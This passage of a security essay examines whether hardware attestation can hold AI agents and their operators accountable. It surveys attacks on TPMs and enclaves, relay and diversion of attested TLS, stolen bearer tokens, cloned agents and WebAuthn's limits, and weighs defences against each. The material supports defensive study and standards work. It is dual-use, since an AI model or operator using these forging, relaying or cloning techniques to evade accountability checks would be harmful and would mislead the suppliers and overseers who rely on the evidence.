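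A more recent attack affects the "portable" tier of Drake's registry. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a YubiKey 5 by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. He used about €11,000 of equipment and had to open the device. The flaw was in code by the chipmaker Infineon, whose TPMs had it too, and it went undetected through 14 years and about 80 high-level security certifications. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, acknowledged that somebody who recovered a YubiKey's attestation secret could create a fictitious YubiKey that passes as genuine. Newer YubiKeys use different code, but nobody can update the firmware on the old ones.

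Android phones can attest that a key is stored in secure hardware, and apps use this to refuse phones whose owners have modified the operating system. As with FIDO security keys, manufacturers traditionally put the same attestation key in large batches of phones. Some of these keys leaked, and people used copies to pass off their modified phones as unmodified. Google publishes a list of revoked keys with reasons such as key compromise, and apps can check each attestation against it.

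Revoking a shared key also invalidates attestations from the uncompromised phones in the batch. Google has therefore moved newer phones to short-lived certificates that they fetch over the internet, so that one leak does less harm. Under the old system, a leaked key wasn't evidence against any particular owner, because it could have come from any phone in the batch.

The table gives the main attacks in order of the hardware they affect.

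| Attack | Access needed | Cost, time or reliability | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Software on the machine, or a fast network link to it | 4 to 20 minutes on Intel's TPM; 5 hours over a network | Signing keys from two kinds of TPM | Intel fixed its firmware; STMicroelectronics fixed its chip |
| faulTPM (2023) | Physical | About $200; 2 to 3 hours | All secrets in some AMD firmware TPMs | Typically out of scope; protections promised for future products |
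| EUCLEAK (2024) | Physical, with the device open | About €11,000 | Keys from YubiKeys and other Infineon-based devices | New code in new YubiKeys; no update for old ones |
| Leaked Android keys | A copy of a leaked key | Little or nothing for people who copy one | Modified phones pass as untouched | Revocation; short-lived certificates on newer phones |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Key for signing Intel SGX quotes | Out of scope; no patch |
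| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000; 3 or 15 minutes, by different accounts | Forged Intel quotes; Nvidia attestation passed without protection | Out of scope; no patch |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief physical visit, plus host software | $159 in parts | False measurements in signed Intel TDX reports | Researchers told Intel and AMD in advance |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Worked every time | Forged AMD reports | Main server chips patched in late 2025 |
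| BreakFAST (2026) | Hypervisor | Worked every time; 1 to 25 milliseconds | Forged AMD reports | AMD acknowledged two vulnerabilities |
| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor | Worked every time | Control of attested AMD virtual machines | In scope; AMD issued an advisory |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Shown in laboratory tests | Leaked data and keys, no forged reports | Fix dated August; firmware for server makers planned for November |
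| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a plug-in device | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts to open memory | Forged AMD reports | Fix dated August; firmware for server makers planned for December |

### When the suspect owns the machine

A threat model lists the attackers a design should withstand. Intel's and AMD's threat models for their server products include hostile software, even the cloud company's own, but exclude people who attach equipment to the memory. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them no update could change how current processors encrypt memory, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

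The exclusion makes sense for the customers Intel had in mind. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and curious administrators, and can reasonably leave physical security to the cloud company. In return, it gets protection for a terabyte of memory at a tolerable speed. AMD doesn't always hold to the exclusion. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that might have let somebody run their own code on the security processor. AMD patched it anyway, as an extra layer of defence.

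Holding an operator accountable reverses this arrangement, because the person with a reason to forge the evidence often has physical control of the machine. Suppose Dana's employer runs its agents on its own server and wants to avoid the $40,000 invoice. It can open the case, replace the kernel and take as long as it needs. The equipment for TEE.fail would cost 2.5 percent of the invoice. The usual severity ratings are a poor guide to this risk. AMD's bulletin rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and describes an attacker who already has administrator privileges on the server, as its owner does.

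Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in blockchain networks before anyone applied it to agents. Many of those networks let strangers contribute machines and relied on attestation so that nobody had to trust the strangers. But the chipmakers had designed the servers for data centres, where they relied on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. The networks were therefore still trusting the strangers not to physically tamper with their own machines.

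### Owned and rented machines

If Dana's employer instead rents a virtual machine from a cloud company, the employer controls neither the hypervisor nor the building, so it can't carry out any of the server attacks in the table without help from the cloud company or an insider there. The cloud company has little interest in who pays for Dana's supplies and a lot to lose from helping a customer fake evidence. Renting a whole physical server falls in between, because the customer usually runs its own hypervisor but still can't get into the building.

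The advantage disappears if the cloud company is the suspect. A host accused of running a cheaper model than the customer paid for has its own hypervisor and technicians, and a financial motive.

The supplier also needs to know that the machine was rented, which an ordinary quote doesn't establish. Chipmakers protect a running program and measure its software, but *Physical integrity* treats custody as a separate matter, meaning who physically holds the machine and whether they keep it safe from tampering. The essay reports that a quote from Google's TDX machines showed genuine Intel hardware and the expected firmware but carried no signature from Google. Because Google publishes that firmware, the essay notes, the same files on a server in a basement would give a quote that looks identical. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do include the cloud company's signature, but they require the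 customer to trust more of that company's software.

No such arrangement helps with Dana's laptop. Her employer owns it, she carries it home, and a repair shop may have it for a week. Cloud companies also keep no customer record for agents on personal machines, so the hardware evidence is weakest where a supplier most wants it.

### What defenders can do

Patches and version checks work well against flaws like Fabricked. AMD's bulletin lists the version number that an attestation report should show after each fix, and a verifier can refuse anything older. An attacker can't report a higher number, because the signing key depends on the version. But somebody has to update the verifier's policy, and the server's manufacturer has to pass the new firmware on to its customers. A version check also does nothing against TEE.fail, which used a machine that was fully up to date.

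Revocation deals with stolen keys only if someone discovers the theft. Intel can revoke one server processor's certificate without affecting the others, but a verifier cannot tell whether a stolen key signed a particular quote, as the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) explains. Android's leaked keys were discovered because many people were using them. An operator who extracts a single key for a single dispute has strong reason to keep the theft secret.

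Individual certificates partly limit the damage. An attacker with one stolen Intel key can forge any number of quotes, but they all lead back to one processor. A registry that counts processors would count them as one device, so the attacker would have to break another processor for each new identity. If a verifier checks only that a quote comes from some genuine Intel chip, one broken server anywhere is enough to forge any number of identities.

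Intel and AMD look to data-centre security to defend against physical attacks. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical controls at Google's sites. To carry out an interposer attack there, somebody would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a running server and get it out again, and several people would be likely to notice. That is a good defence against strangers. However, when KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, an interposer attack on DDR4 servers that cost under €50, it named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes in and warned that the attack leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery. The warning about traces probably refers to the server rather than to camera footage, but a customer in a dispute can inspect neither.

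Other projects try to prove where a machine is. The Proof of Cloud alliance checks that a given processor is in a given provider's data centre and adds it to a registry. *Physical integrity* describes this as an early effort that will be hard to scale, because somebody has to verify each processor. Intel has specified a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The signature would accompany the quote. When *Physical integrity* appeared, Intel hadn't released the tools for this, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option of accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure.

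Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, had the most confident reply to TEE.fail. BuilderNet is a network whose machines assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. It was one of Chuang and colleagues' targets, but Flashbots pointed out that they had attacked a laboratory copy. The real network admits only approved operators, who must use vetted cloud companies, and it checks their internet addresses as well as their attestations. Flashbots concluded that it didn't need to change anything, though it plans to use proof of location to let more operators in.

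The reply is fair, but most of the protection it describes comes from an organisation deciding whom to admit. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response either already had admission controls or added them afterwards. For an agent registry, the equivalent would be a list of approved hosting companies, each with a legal name and an address, which is much of what advocates of registration originally wanted.

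### Old quotes and innocent owners

A break also affects quotes already on file. Suppose the supplier keeps the quote from Dana's laptop, and two years later researchers show that its model of TPM leaks keys. The signature on the old quote is still valid. But anyone with the key could have produced that quote last week, including the original nonce, so Dana's employer can now deny that the laptop ever signed it. The denial may be false, and how much weight a judge would give it is a separate question, but the supplier can no longer use the quote to refute it.

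The supplier can protect itself in part by having an independent service timestamp the quote on the day it arrives. A forger can't backdate the timestamp, so a forged quote would require someone to have extracted the key before the order. If extracting the key takes hours of physical access, this considerably narrows the possibilities for forgery.

A timestamp helps less with flaws that existed before anyone reported them. AMD's servers were already vulnerable to Fabricked before it was reported, so a timestamp from the summer of 2025 proves only that the attestation report is that old. The firmware version in the report is more useful. A report from patched firmware is safe from Fabricked, though perhaps not from Mior, and one from older firmware is open to doubt. The firmware version doesn't help with TEE.fail, because Intel has no patched version.

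An owner who expects trouble over an agent's orders may be able to disown them without forging anything, just by pointing out that the machine is of a vulnerable type and that several people had access to it. Signers of ordinary digital documents have long been able to claim that someone stole their key. Hardware keys were supposed to make this excuse implausible, but each published key extraction makes it a little more plausible again.

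The same weakness can harm innocent people. If a technician extracts the key while repairing Dana's laptop, the laptop still works and nobody has reason to suspect the theft. The technician can then sign orders from another country, and the supplier will trace each one to a serial number belonging to Dana's employer. Second-hand equipment carries a similar risk, since a previous owner may have kept a copy of the key.

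The employer would find this hard to undo in Drake's registry. Other companies may already have refused the permanent identifier, and the central index would show a genuine chip with a clean enrolment. The employer would have to prove that the laptop did not sign the orders, perhaps from network logs or the supplier's record of where the orders came from. Attacks that extract the key are more dangerous to an innocent owner than attacks that corrupt the measurements, because with corrupted measurements the signature still comes from the chip in the machine that the attacker controls.

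## Can genuine evidence be relayed or copied?

Someone may be able to hide where an order came from without breaking a chip. A working TPM signs an accurate quote for whoever can get a request to it, and a quote is a short message that anyone can forward. It may therefore accompany an order from a different computer, or arrive over a network connection to a machine other than the one that produced it. Tokens, software keys and whole agents are even easier to move, because people can copy them.

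A nonce doesn't prevent relaying. If the supplier sends a fresh random number and gets it back in a signed quote, some chip must have signed the quote after the supplier sent the number. But the number may have passed through several computers on its way to that chip. In an old story, a beginner plays two chess grandmasters by post and forwards each one's moves to the other. Both grandmasters receive fresh, genuine grandmaster moves, but the beginner who signs the letters doesn't choose them.

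A new signature may cover old measurements. In slides for a March 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), supporters of one proposal noted that complete freshness would require the enclave to measure itself again.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described the basic problem in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. In Parno's example, a user wants to know whether malware has taken over a computer with a TPM, and asks for a quote. The malware forwards the request over the internet to a clean computer that the attacker owns. That computer's TPM returns a valid quote, so the user trusts the infected machine. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, because the attacker's TPM takes the place of the user's own.

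The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help, because it shows only that the reply came from a genuine TPM. The user still can't tell whether that TPM is the one in the computer in front of them. To give users a reliable way to reach the right TPM, Parno suggested that manufacturers print a hash of its public key on the case for a phone camera to read, or add a port that connects directly to it. Neither became a standard feature of laptops.

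Dana's supplier can't see her laptop, but if her employer has registered the laptop's attestation key with the supplier, then the supplier, unlike Parno's user, can reject a quote from any other chip. A cuckoo attack would then have to happen during registration, and an IT department can largely prevent that by registering each laptop as it comes out of the box, before malware can get in.

Remote enrolment is weaker. In Drake's registry, the registrar confirms that its commands reached a single genuine TPM, but the applicant's software delivers those commands and could forward them to a TPM in another building. This hardly affects a count of chips, since the distant TPM still counts as one, but it means that a registry entry doesn't prove the agent ran on a particular computer.

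### Attaching a quote to a connection

Clients usually reach an enclave over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a public value g^x, the server sends g^y, and both can then compute a secret, g^xy, that an eavesdropper can't. The server also shows a certificate for its long-term key and signs the conversation so far. Both sides derive the key for the rest of the connection from the secret and a transcript of the handshake:

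k = f(g^xy, transcript)

The certificate shows the client whose server it has reached, but not what software the server runs. Attested TLS adds a quote that identifies the software, and engineers have tried three ways of adding it.

With attestation before the handshake, the enclave creates a key pair, gets a quote that covers the public key, and sends the same quote to every client. Intel's RA-TLS works like this. This method needs no change to TLS, but the quote contains no nonce from the client and may be old.

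When attestation happens during the TLS handshake, the client sends a nonce in its opening message and the enclave gets a new quote before the handshake ends. The quote is fresh, but this requires changing the TLS protocol.

With attestation after the handshake, the two sides set up an ordinary connection and exchange the quote over it. Both sides derive a value called an exporter from the connection's secrets, and the enclave puts it in the quote's data field. If an attacker sits between the client and a genuine enclave, with a separate connection to each, the two connections have different secrets and therefore different exporters. The exporter in the enclave's quote then won't match the one the client computed. An IETF draft sets out this approach for both the passport and the background-check models.

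### Diversion

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal that added freshness to it. In both, the server sends its attestation quote in place of the usual certificate. The client therefore checks what software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave, and every measurement will match.

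Suppose a dozen cloud companies run the same open-source program for serving models. Dana's agent tries to contact the company her employer pays, but an attacker diverts it to one of the others. Her employer keeps the quote and later complains to the wrong company about the model's decision.

Diversion also makes a single compromised machine much more dangerous. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises one enclave anywhere could use it against every attested connection of this kind. A cloud provider wouldn't have to interfere with the network. In the blog post *Move fast, make shit*, the engineer deeglaze observes that the provider decides which machine runs each customer's job, so it could send a chosen customer to the compromised one.

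The obvious fix is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the quote, so that the client checks both. The client then depends on certificate authorities again, which some designers of attested TLS had hoped to avoid.

### Relaying

A relay attack is worse for the client, which accepts a quote from a genuine enclave while sending its data to a different computer that may not be an enclave at all. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) looked for such attacks on attestation that takes place during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for any way an attacker who controls the network could break a stated property, assuming the underlying cryptography is perfect. They started from a model in which they had already fixed the diversion problem, so any attack they found would be a different one.

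The researchers tried seven choices for the quote's data field. ProVerif found a relay attack on each.

| Data in the quote | What it fails to fix | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Which server answered | Meta's system, at first |
| A separate attestation nonce | Which server answered | None named |
| An early exporter, derived from the client's opening message | Anything the server contributed | None named |
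| The server's public key | Who else holds the private key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Which server answered | None named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Who else holds the private key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype and Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Who else holds the private key | An IETF draft, since withdrawn |

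They tested for three strengths of binding. The strongest, which implies the other two, would tie the quote to *k*, the key that encrypts the client's data. A weaker one would tie it to the key that protects part of the handshake, and the weakest would tie it to the shared secret g^xy. None of the seven achieved even the weakest, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to an IETF mailing list.

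Part of the problem is that the enclave sends its quote before *k* exists, so the quote can't cover *k*. The client also hasn't confirmed the server's identity by then. The researchers proposed a different value and a change to the server's signature that would tie the quote to the handshake key. But they doubt that anyone can reach the strongest level during the handshake without damaging other properties of TLS.

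How much access an attacker needs depends on the design. If the quote covers only a nonce, the attacker only needs to be on the network between client and server. If it covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. NIST's entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, mentions physical access to the server and side-channel attacks as ways to get this key. The key can also leak without any attack on the hardware, for example if another system creates it and sends it to the enclave. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes protecting the key with SVSM, a small privileged layer inside an AMD virtual machine.

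This private key belongs to the software in the enclave and is separate from the attestation key in the chip. Even if the attestation key stays safe, quotes can still authenticate the wrong connection. Dana's employer could end up with a flawless record showing that an approved model recommended the $40,000 order, when the recommendation came from an unknown computer.

### What the vendors did

The Cocos AI project, which develops an open-source system for confidential AI, was the first to acknowledge the relay problem. Its response, *TLS and TEEs*, accepted that the project's design was vulnerable, as were Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).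 The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack, though it hadn't used formal methods.

Most of the dates below come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) submitted to the IETF.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to a vendor |
| 11 January 2026 | They inform the IETF |
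| 27 February | Cocos AI acknowledges the attacks in public |
| 23 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 |
| 26 March | The flaw enters the public catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 |
| 22 July | The consortium archives its vulnerable prototype |
| 23 July | The vulnerable IETF draft's authors withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast, rated 7.4 |
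| 4 September | Privasys, another vendor, moves two of its programs to attestation after the handshake |

The official record for Cocos AI covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. A complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the weakness, and there was no patch when the record came out in March. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

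OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reproduces a record from later that month, which limits the problem in Contrast to versions before 1.16.0. Those versions accepted any valid report with the right measurements and firmware, whichever machine had produced it. To exploit this, an attacker had to intercept the traffic and control one machine from which they could extract secrets or forge reports. With a key stolen from one server, as in TEE.fail, they could then impersonate a Contrast service running anywhere.

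Sardar and colleagues emphasize the severity scores, noting that 7.5 matches Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw in TLS software, and exceeds Fabricked's 5.9. They call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because their list has no score for TEE.fail, which forged quotes from a fully updated Intel server. Their count of 14 published records also needs care, since it includes two databases' entries for the same flaw, seven advisories from Privasys alone, and one for Contrast about a different problem with software images. But four independent implementations had the same weakness, which suggests more strongly than the scores do that the design itself is hard to get right.

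### Is the fault in the hardware or the protocol?

Suppliers of confidential computing responded that their hardware had worked correctly. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the findings but blames the way engineers combined attestation with TLS, since the quotes were genuine and the enclaves still protected their contents. Van Lare is a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative that checks each enclave first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and uses that secret to set up the connection.

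Van Lare is right about where the fault lies, and the researchers don't dispute it, but the alternative has a gap. Van Lare argues that an impostor machine running the same software would never receive the secret because it couldn't pass attestation. But diversion leads to a genuine enclave with the same software, which could pass. Someone still has to decide which enclaves may apply for the secret, which requires a list of machines or their owners.

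For accountability, it makes little difference whether the hardware or the protocol fails. A supplier relies on both, and a genuine quote on the wrong connection misleads the supplier as badly as a forged one.

The standards dispute is about whether attestation during the handshake can be made to resist relaying. The withdrawn draft's successor, IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), puts a hash of both sides' opening messages into the quote. Those messages include g^x, g^y and fresh random numbers, so the hash differs for every connection. Yaron Sheffer and the other engineers behind the new draft argue that this resists relaying as well as an exporter would. Sardar and colleagues reply that the opening messages are public, and that only a value containing a shared secret would prevent relaying.

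Whether genuine evidence can be relayed or copied seems to depend largely on where the TLS software runs. An enclave that runs TLS itself can make sure it signs only for its own connections. If TLS runs outside, the enclave has to rely on another program to report the opening messages correctly. The successor draft recommends that the enclave compute the value itself where possible. It also states that the protocol alone guarantees only that the enclave knows the server's identity key. Other safeguards must ensure that the enclave created the key and hasn't leaked it.

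Some engineers questioned the assumption about leaked keys. The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 record that Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the server's private key, when an attacker might get another key instead. Sardar answered that this was the case in which they had found the attack, and that brief leaks and faulty key delivery were both possible. Hannes Tschofenig said he had been puzzled by what people assumed attackers could and couldn't do.

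Attestation after the handshake looks stronger, but nobody has shown that it is free of problems. Sardar's slides from March list "no known attacks" against it, but Sardar co-wrote the leading proposal, and its formal analysis was still under way. According to minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked at an earlier meeting what would stop an application from using the connection before the attestation result arrived. A purchasing site would have this problem if it accepted Dana's order and checked the quote a second later.

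A machine running a long-lived agent may attest several times over one connection. Jonathan Hoyland told the March meeting that the proposed method doesn't prove that the same device answered each time. Sardar expected TPM measurements taken at run time to solve this. The supplier could also require the same registered attestation key in every reply, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

The working group's page, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, lists only one adopted document, which covers security goals and use cases. Both designs were still individual proposals in their latest listed versions, from September 2026. A company that wants attested connections for its agents therefore has no finished standard to follow, but attesting after the handshake, using an exporter, is currently the safer choice.

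### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

Most agents log in once and receive a token, a string of text that they attach to each later request, rather than presenting a quote with every action. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which means that any program holding it can use it.

In August 2025, thieves stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to copy data. Google's investigators estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce's systems treated the thieves' requests as Drift's.

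Strong hardware at login doesn't prevent relaying or copying if the login produces a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. In version 03 of the registry, Drake hides the hardware checks behind enrolment and gives suppliers a standard signed token that existing software can verify. A valid signature shows that the registrar issued the token, but not that the sender is the agent it was issued to.

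Drake's version 05 fixes this weakness by requiring a signature with each request, so a copied token is useless without the agent's private key. This is called proof of possession. Under DPoP, an IETF standard from 2023, the agent signs the web address, the time and a hash of the token, but not the body of the request, where an order's price would be. Drake's signature can cover the body too, which would protect the $40,000 figure.

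The private key also has to be hard to copy. If the agent keeps it in a file beside the token, a thief can take both. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials apply the same idea to browser logins, with a key that the computer's TPM can hold. They would suit an agent like Dana's that buys through a website.

The evidence must also show that the key belongs to the machine that produced the quote. Reddy (2026) warned an IETF mailing list that certificate-issuing systems may check the attestation and the private key separately. A company could then pass with a quote from a well-kept laptop and a key from another computer. Drake's enrolment prevents this by confirming that both keys are in one TPM, and a quote that contains a hash of the public key can do the same for an enclave.

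As Drake concedes, proof of possession can't stop malware on the enrolled machine, which can get signatures from the TPM just as Dana's agent does. Google says its scheme forces thieves to act on the victim's own device, where security software is more likely to notice them. An intruder with brief access could also collect signatures for later use, so the DPoP standard lets a server require its own nonce in each signature. The intruder then needs access to the laptop for as long as the fraud continues. This limits the damage considerably, but a moment of access is still enough to place a single fraudulent order.

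### Copied machines

A virtual machine is mostly a collection of files, and administrators routinely copy those files. They save a snapshot before an update and restore it if the update fails, or they start twenty copies of a machine that works. The copies include any private keys that were on the original.

An ordinary virtual TPM doesn't prevent this, because its secrets are also data that the host can copy. Drake's version 03 lists virtual TPMs among components whose keys nobody can clone. That overstates their security, although the registry's trust tiers do treat virtual TPMs as something a cloud company can create at will.

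Enclaves are harder to copy while they are running, because the processor encrypts their memory with keys that the host can't read. But the host can start a second enclave from the same image, and its launch measurement will be identical. In *No Forking Way* (2023), Samira Briongos, Ghassan Karame and colleagues analysed 72 applications for Intel SGX and found about 20 percent vulnerable to an attacker who ran several copies and divided the inputs among them.

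Suppose Dana's employer limits its purchasing agent to $5,000 a month, and the agent keeps the running total inside an enclave. If somebody runs two copies, each can spend $5,000 because neither has a record of the other's purchases. Restoring a saved copy from the first of the month would also reset the total to zero. In both cases, every attestation quote would be accurate.

A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up, protects against restored versions. The agent increases the counter with each purchase and stores its value with the total, so an old copy will have a lower number than the hardware does. Briongos and colleagues found that some applications with such counters could still be attacked by running copies side by side. The surest remedy is to keep the total outside the agent, on the employer's purchasing system or with the supplier.

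Copying can also compromise the random numbers that cryptography depends on. In 2010, Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed that TLS software could reuse "random" values after a snapshot was restored, which could reveal a server's signing key. Sardar and colleagues raise the same concern about attested TLS, where two copies with the same random state might generate the same private key. They also cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The attestation report wouldn't reveal any of these problems, because the processor signs the data field without interpreting it and has no information about how the software chose its key.

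### Copied agents

An agent is often easier to copy than a virtual machine. Its program, prompts, memory, access keys and tokens may all be in one folder, and a colleague who wants the same agent may copy the whole folder without meaning any harm. The supplier then receives orders from two agents with one identity. If their records conflict, the supplier can't tell which agent is the original, and that question may not have a useful answer.

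Keeping the key in a TPM stops a copy on another computer from signing, but any number of copies on Dana's laptop could share the key. Telling them apart would require each copy to generate its own key at startup and get a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour. A certificate authority could then count the copies and refuse the eleventh if the employer had paid for ten. This doesn't help if someone copies a running agent whose key is in ordinary memory.

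Many security keys include a counter with every signature, and a website that receives a repeated or lower number has reason to suspect that the key was cloned. An agent could number its orders in the same way. If the supplier received two different orders numbered 318, it could suspend the account and call Dana's employer. This method detects a copy only after both the original and the copy have been used with the same supplier, and restoring the agent from a backup would set off a false alarm because it would reuse old numbers.

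### Measuring how near the chip is

If relaying means that the wrong chip answers from somewhere else, one might try to measure how far away the chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes puts an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between question and answer, and *p* is the least time the chip needs to compute the answer. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published protocols based on this idea in 1993. Some modern car keys similarly use short radio pulses to stop thieves from relaying the signal from a key inside the house.

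The method needs a chip that answers almost instantly. An error of one millisecond in *p* means an error of 150 kilometres in the distance. TPMs can take more than 100 milliseconds to produce a signature, and the time varies between models. In 100 milliseconds, light could reach a chip 15,000 kilometres away and return, so an attacker's fast TPM on another continent might answer sooner than a slow TPM on the user's desk.

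Aritra Dhar, Ivan Puddu and colleagues designed ProximiTEE (2020) to protect SGX attestation from relaying. A small trusted device plugs into the computer, exchanges many quick messages with the enclave, and measures the delays. The enclave doesn't need to produce a slow signature for each reply, so the device can detect the extra delay when messages are relayed over a network. A data centre owner could use such devices to check that each enclave is in the expected machine.

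Dana's supplier can't use one so easily. It would have to trust whoever plugged the device in, and if that was Dana's employer, the supplier would still be relying on the employer's word. Timing over the internet can at best rule out great distances. Given the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the responding computer is within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out another continent but not a computer next door. Honest users can also look suspicious, for example if Dana is working from a hotel abroad over a company network that sends all her traffic through head office.

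Proximity checks also locate only the chip that replied, but the supplier wants to know where the order came from.

### An order composed elsewhere

Suppose the supplier has taken every reasonable precaution: it has the laptop's attestation key on file from the day the laptop was new, sends a nonce with each order, and requires a quote that contains a hash of the order. Even if the $40,000 order passes every check, an intruder could have written it on a computer in another country and sent it to malware on Dana's laptop. The malware could then have had the TPM sign a quote containing the order's hash. The TPM receives only the hash, so it cannot identify which program wrote the order.

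The employer can make this harder by configuring the TPM to use the signing key only when its registers hold approved values, so that the key works only if the laptop started with approved software. This would stop someone who had booted a different operating system, but not an intruder who took over the agent after an approved start.

A better arrangement would put the key in an enclave with a small ordering program that signs only orders it has built itself. The program could accept a product number and a quantity, look up the price, and sign the order if it is within the limit. The supplier would then know that the order's text came from that program, but the product number and quantity would still come from outside the enclave, from Dana's agent or from anything able to imitate it.

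In Dana's case, the model runs on the cloud company's servers, so part of every order already comes from outside the laptop. Showing that the model recommended the purchase would require the cloud company to sign a report covering the request and the reply, the agent to include a hash of that report in the order, and the laptop's quote to cover the order with the hash. Malware could still discard the model's advice to buy $400 of printer paper and send its own order for $40,000 of equipment, but it would have no report from the cloud company recommending that equipment. The supplier or the employer's purchasing system would catch the difference if it compared the order with the model's reply, unless the malware had first caused the model to recommend the larger order.

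## Does attestation show which person was in control?

Even if the supplier could be sure that the order came from Dana's laptop, it wouldn't know whether Dana had placed it. A chip can report that somebody touched a button or passed a fingerprint check, but not that person's name. *The Human Root of Trust* therefore claims too much when it says a hardware key establishes that a trusted device "is being used by that person right now".

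### A touch, a fingerprint and a passkey

Many people already approve things with hardware when they log in with a security key or a passkey, a login key that a phone or computer holds in place of a password. Both use a web standard called WebAuthn. PPC Land reports that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the third version as a finished standard in August 2026. When Dana logs in to the supplier's site, her device produces

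signature = Sign(authenticator data || H(client data))

The client data includes the site's address and a nonce. The authenticator data includes several yes-or-no flags, two of which concern the person at the device.

The "user present" flag means that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it. W3C's *Web Authentication* notes that this kind of test can't recognise who that was. The test is useful against malware, which can't touch the device, but the flag would be the same whether Dana or the office cleaner touched it.

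The "user verified" flag means that the device checked a PIN, password, fingerprint or face before it signed. The check happens inside the device, and the website receives only the result. W3C warns that this result gives the website no "concrete identification of the user". If a credential passes the check twice, the website can infer that the same user was present both times. But a "user" may be several people, because some devices let more than one person enrol a fingerprint, and a family may share a PIN. If Dana's husband has enrolled his thumb on her laptop, the supplier can't distinguish his approvals from hers.

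W3C also tells websites that registered a credential without such a check to ask for another form of proof before relying on its first "verified" result. Otherwise, somebody who found an unprotected security key might set a PIN on it and pass as its verified owner.

Synced passkeys also weaken the link to the device. A traditional security key never releases its private key, but Apple's and Google's password managers copy a passkey to all of a person's devices through an encrypted cloud account. Apple also lets people share passkeys with a group of contacts. Dana's approval could therefore have come from her laptop, her phone or an old tablet that her son uses. Synced passkeys make sense for ordinary logins, because someone who loses a phone can still get into their accounts. For a $40,000 order, the supplier might prefer a key that stays on one device. WebAuthn flags whether a credential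 can be backed up, so the supplier could refuse any that can.

### Where the name comes from

To link a fingerprint to a named person, somebody has to check who the person is and record which credential they received, a process called identity proofing. The checker typically examines a passport or driving licence, confirms that it is genuine and compares the photograph with the applicant's face. Dana's employer did something similar when it hired her, and its records show that it issued laptop 4471 to her and watched her set up the fingerprint reader. Those records make a "user verified" flag from that laptop reasonable evidence that the user was Dana.

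After that, the hardware preserves the link even if the link is mistaken. US employers must examine a new employee's documents for Form I-9, which confirms that the person may work in the country. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that North Korean IT workers applying for remote jobs can defeat this check with false documents or with help from someone in the United States. An accomplice may also appear on camera at the interview while the real worker answers by phone or chat, on the pretext of technical trouble.

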